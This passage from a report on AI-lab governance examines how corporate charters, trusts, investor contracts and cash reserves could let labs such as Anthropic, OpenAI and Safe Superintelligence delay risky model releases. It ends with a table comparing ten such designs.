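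Directors face little risk of paying damages if they fail to balance the interests properly. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under the Delaware Code, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's charter provides otherwise.

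A lab could use that exception to make its directors more accountable. Its charter could make ignoring the public benefit a breach of loyalty, so that directors might have to pay damages. The charter could also require public reports and checks by an outside body. By default, a public benefit corporation has to report on its mission only every two years, and only to its stockholders. A lab could therefore release a dangerous model shortly after one report and not have to discuss it for almost two years.

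Greco and Guarnera explain that the stockholders in the MPower Financing case, decided in July 2026, complained only about the search for a better price. They did not argue that the directors had neglected the public or the people the company affected. The court did not decide whether a stricter standard of review might apply when a public benefit corporation sells control. A future case about a rushed AI release could therefore turn out differently, although the directors would still have strong legal protection.

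A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's lab xAI registered as one in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. After the change, its directors no longer had a legal duty to consider a public benefit in their decisions, though the change did not require xAI to release anything sooner.

Delaware's rules require no special vote to give up public benefit status, so a company normally needs only the approval of its board and a majority of the voting stock. Anthropic's founders could supply that majority of the votes themselves, but a board majority elected by the trust should be able to block the change. OpenAI would need its Foundation's approval to change its mission. These added controls give the public benefit status much of its strength at both companies.

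### Safe Superintelligence's plan to wait

Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who fired Altman in 2023, left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company promised to pursue one goal and one product, and to "scale in peace", according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). It planned to build a safe superintelligence without releasing other products first, and to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure, according to 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026).

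Investors accepted this. In 2025 Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion without a product or revenue. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake, reportedly for $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the lab still had no product and expected to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

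The plan removes one reason to rush, because the lab has no customers to lose to a rival. It delays sales, but it is less clear that it delays the development of dangerous models. As stated, the plan does not require the lab to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous, and outsiders cannot test a model the lab never releases. In its first two years the lab published no research, and its website had little besides a mission statement and job openings, so it is hard to tell who could overrule Sutskever or whether any contract protects the plan.

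Safe Superintelligence also relies on investors for cash, so how long it can delay a product depends on how fast it spends. A lab with $6 billion that spent $500 million a year could wait 12 years before raising more. If its spending rose tenfold along with its computing power, the same money would last about 14 months. The lab would then have to raise more, and new investors might ask for a product.

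By August 2026 the original plan seemed to be changing. The investor Gavin Baker had said the lab would release its first model that month, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a launch might be close. The lab does not appear to have launched a model by early December. If its first model is an ordinary commercial product, the lab will have dropped its plan, but it probably won't have broken any promise that an outsider could enforce.

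Nvidia has no fund end date, but it sells the chips the lab will use to expand. 余 reports that the lab had previously relied mainly on Google's chips and that Nvidia got unusual access to the lab's secret research. There is no sign that Nvidia asked for an early release. Nvidia would gain from faster growth in computing power even if the lab never sold a product, so its money may put more pressure on training than on release.

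### Terms a lab could write into a financing

A lab that needs outside money can still negotiate how a delay would affect its investors' rights and payments. The simplest term would ban payments that depend on releasing a model by a certain date. Investors already agree to some large financings without tying payment to a release date. SoftBank's 2026 commitment to OpenAI, for example, had only customary closing conditions.

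The ban would also need to cover revenue targets. If an investor promises to invest $5 billion when a lab's annual revenue reaches $10 billion, the lab may need a new model to hit that target, even though the contract doesn't require one. Some of Anthropic's funding from Google and Amazon has depended on revenue or other milestones.

Paying the lab when a model passes a safety test would give it a financial reason to choose an easy test or overlook a worrying result. A payment on a fixed calendar date would not create that incentive or give the lab a reason to rush.

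Investors could also consent to a delay before they put in money. Such a clause might work as follows:

1. The contract names the body that can order a safety delay, such as a trust or a board committee.
2. The investor agrees that a delay ordered by this body does not break the contract or give the investor a right to withdraw.
3. Any deadline in the contract moves back by the length of the delay.
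4. The investor gives up the right to sue over a delay that stays within an agreed limit.

If a milestone were due on June 30 and the lab paused for 90 days, the new deadline would be September 28. Without this clause, the lab might lose the payment because it kept its safety promise.

Managers could abuse the clause by blaming safety for a product that was late for ordinary reasons. An outside evaluator could check the explanation, and the contract could limit how many days the lab may claim. The clause would also need to bind anyone who later bought the shares. Putting it in the company's charter would be the most reliable way to do that, though changing the charter would require enough votes.

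As far as is publicly known, advance consent of this kind is still a proposal, and labs have only given investors warnings. OpenAI once told investors to think of their money as similar to a donation, and Anthropic warns in its filing that it may delay, restrict or withhold models, according to Sharma. A warning makes it harder for investors to claim that the lab misled them, but it does not postpone a payment deadline.

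Sharma also suggests that companies buying AI should negotiate the right to be told when promised protections change, and to leave if necessary. A customer could enforce such a contract without owning stock. But it would probably sue over its own losses, and many customers would rather have a new model sooner.

A cash reserve would directly help a lab pay its bills. EconoTimes reported $70.7 billion of first-year bills for Anthropic. That is about $17.7 billion a quarter, which the company would need if it had no revenue. The table starts from Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and shows how much of the bill would be left if all revenue went toward it.

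| Revenue during the three months | Still to pay from the reserve |
|---|---|
| None | $17.7 billion |
| Half the third-quarter level | $9.2 billion |
| 80% of the third-quarter level | $4.1 billion |
| Same as the third quarter | $0.7 billion |

The true need would be higher because a lab also has to pay staff and cover other costs. A lab would probably still earn some revenue during a delay, but enough customers might leave that a reserve based on normal revenue would be too small.

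Pausing would save little on those bills. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so three months' bills could be well above or below $17.7 billion.

The reserve would also have to grow, because Anthropic's bills rise to an average of roughly $29 billion every three months from October 2027. A rule requiring enough cash to cover the next three months of bills would therefore work better than a fixed sum.

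Anthropic had far more cash than this after its listing, but it could spend that money on more chips. A lab could protect its reserve by putting it in a separate account that managers could use only during a safety delay. The trust or a safety committee would decide when a delay had begun. Under Sharma's more modest proposal, the finance chief would work out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. Sharma treats 90 days as a stress test, not a standard for every lab.

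Investors might object to the returns they lose on a reserve. If they want 20% a year and the account earns 4%, a $17.7 billion reserve costs them about $2.8 billion a year, which is a lot to pay for a delay that may never happen. But a lab without enough cash may have to accept new terms from whoever rescues it, as MPower did.

### The designs side by side

Investors have used the first seven designs in the table, although OpenAI has dropped its return caps. Some financings have no release conditions, but a general ban on such conditions, advance consent to delay and a protected cash reserve appear to be only proposals.

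| Design | Who can order a delay | Who can overrule or replace them | Effect on paying the bills | Who can enforce it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting stock | Managers and the board, as before | Stockholders who still have votes | Raises money without giving up control | The company and its stockholders | Investors can still refuse new money |
| Trust that elects directors | The trust's directors, if they have a majority and agree | At Anthropic, founders and employees together | None | At Anthropic, trustees, the company, founders or large long-term holders | Trustees may learn of a danger too late |
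| Founder super-votes | The founder | Nobody, while the terms last | May deter some investors | Mainly the founder | The founder can also overrule a delay |
| Mission-only duty on safety | Directors, and at OpenAI a safety committee | Whoever appoints the directors | None | At OpenAI, attorneys general and the nonprofit | Managers may call a safety decision commercial |
| Foundation ownership | Directors chosen by the foundation | The foundation | Less debt and better loans, but harder to sell new shares | In the US, mainly attorneys general | It suits companies that can pay for their own growth |
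| Evergreen funds | Nobody new | No change | Money can stay longer, unless investors withdraw it | The fund and its investors | A delay may itself cause withdrawals |
| Return caps | Nobody new | No change | May make it harder to raise money | The parties to the contract | Investors near the cap may want to be paid sooner |
| No payment tied to a release | Nobody new | No change | Promised money still arrives | The lab | Revenue targets can have the same effect |
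| Advance consent to delay | The body named in the contract | Investors, once the agreed limit has passed | Moves payment deadlines back | The lab | Managers may blame safety for ordinary lateness |
| Protected cash reserve | Whoever controls the account | Whoever can change its rules | Covers a fixed number of months | Depends on the contract | It ties up money for a delay that may never happen |
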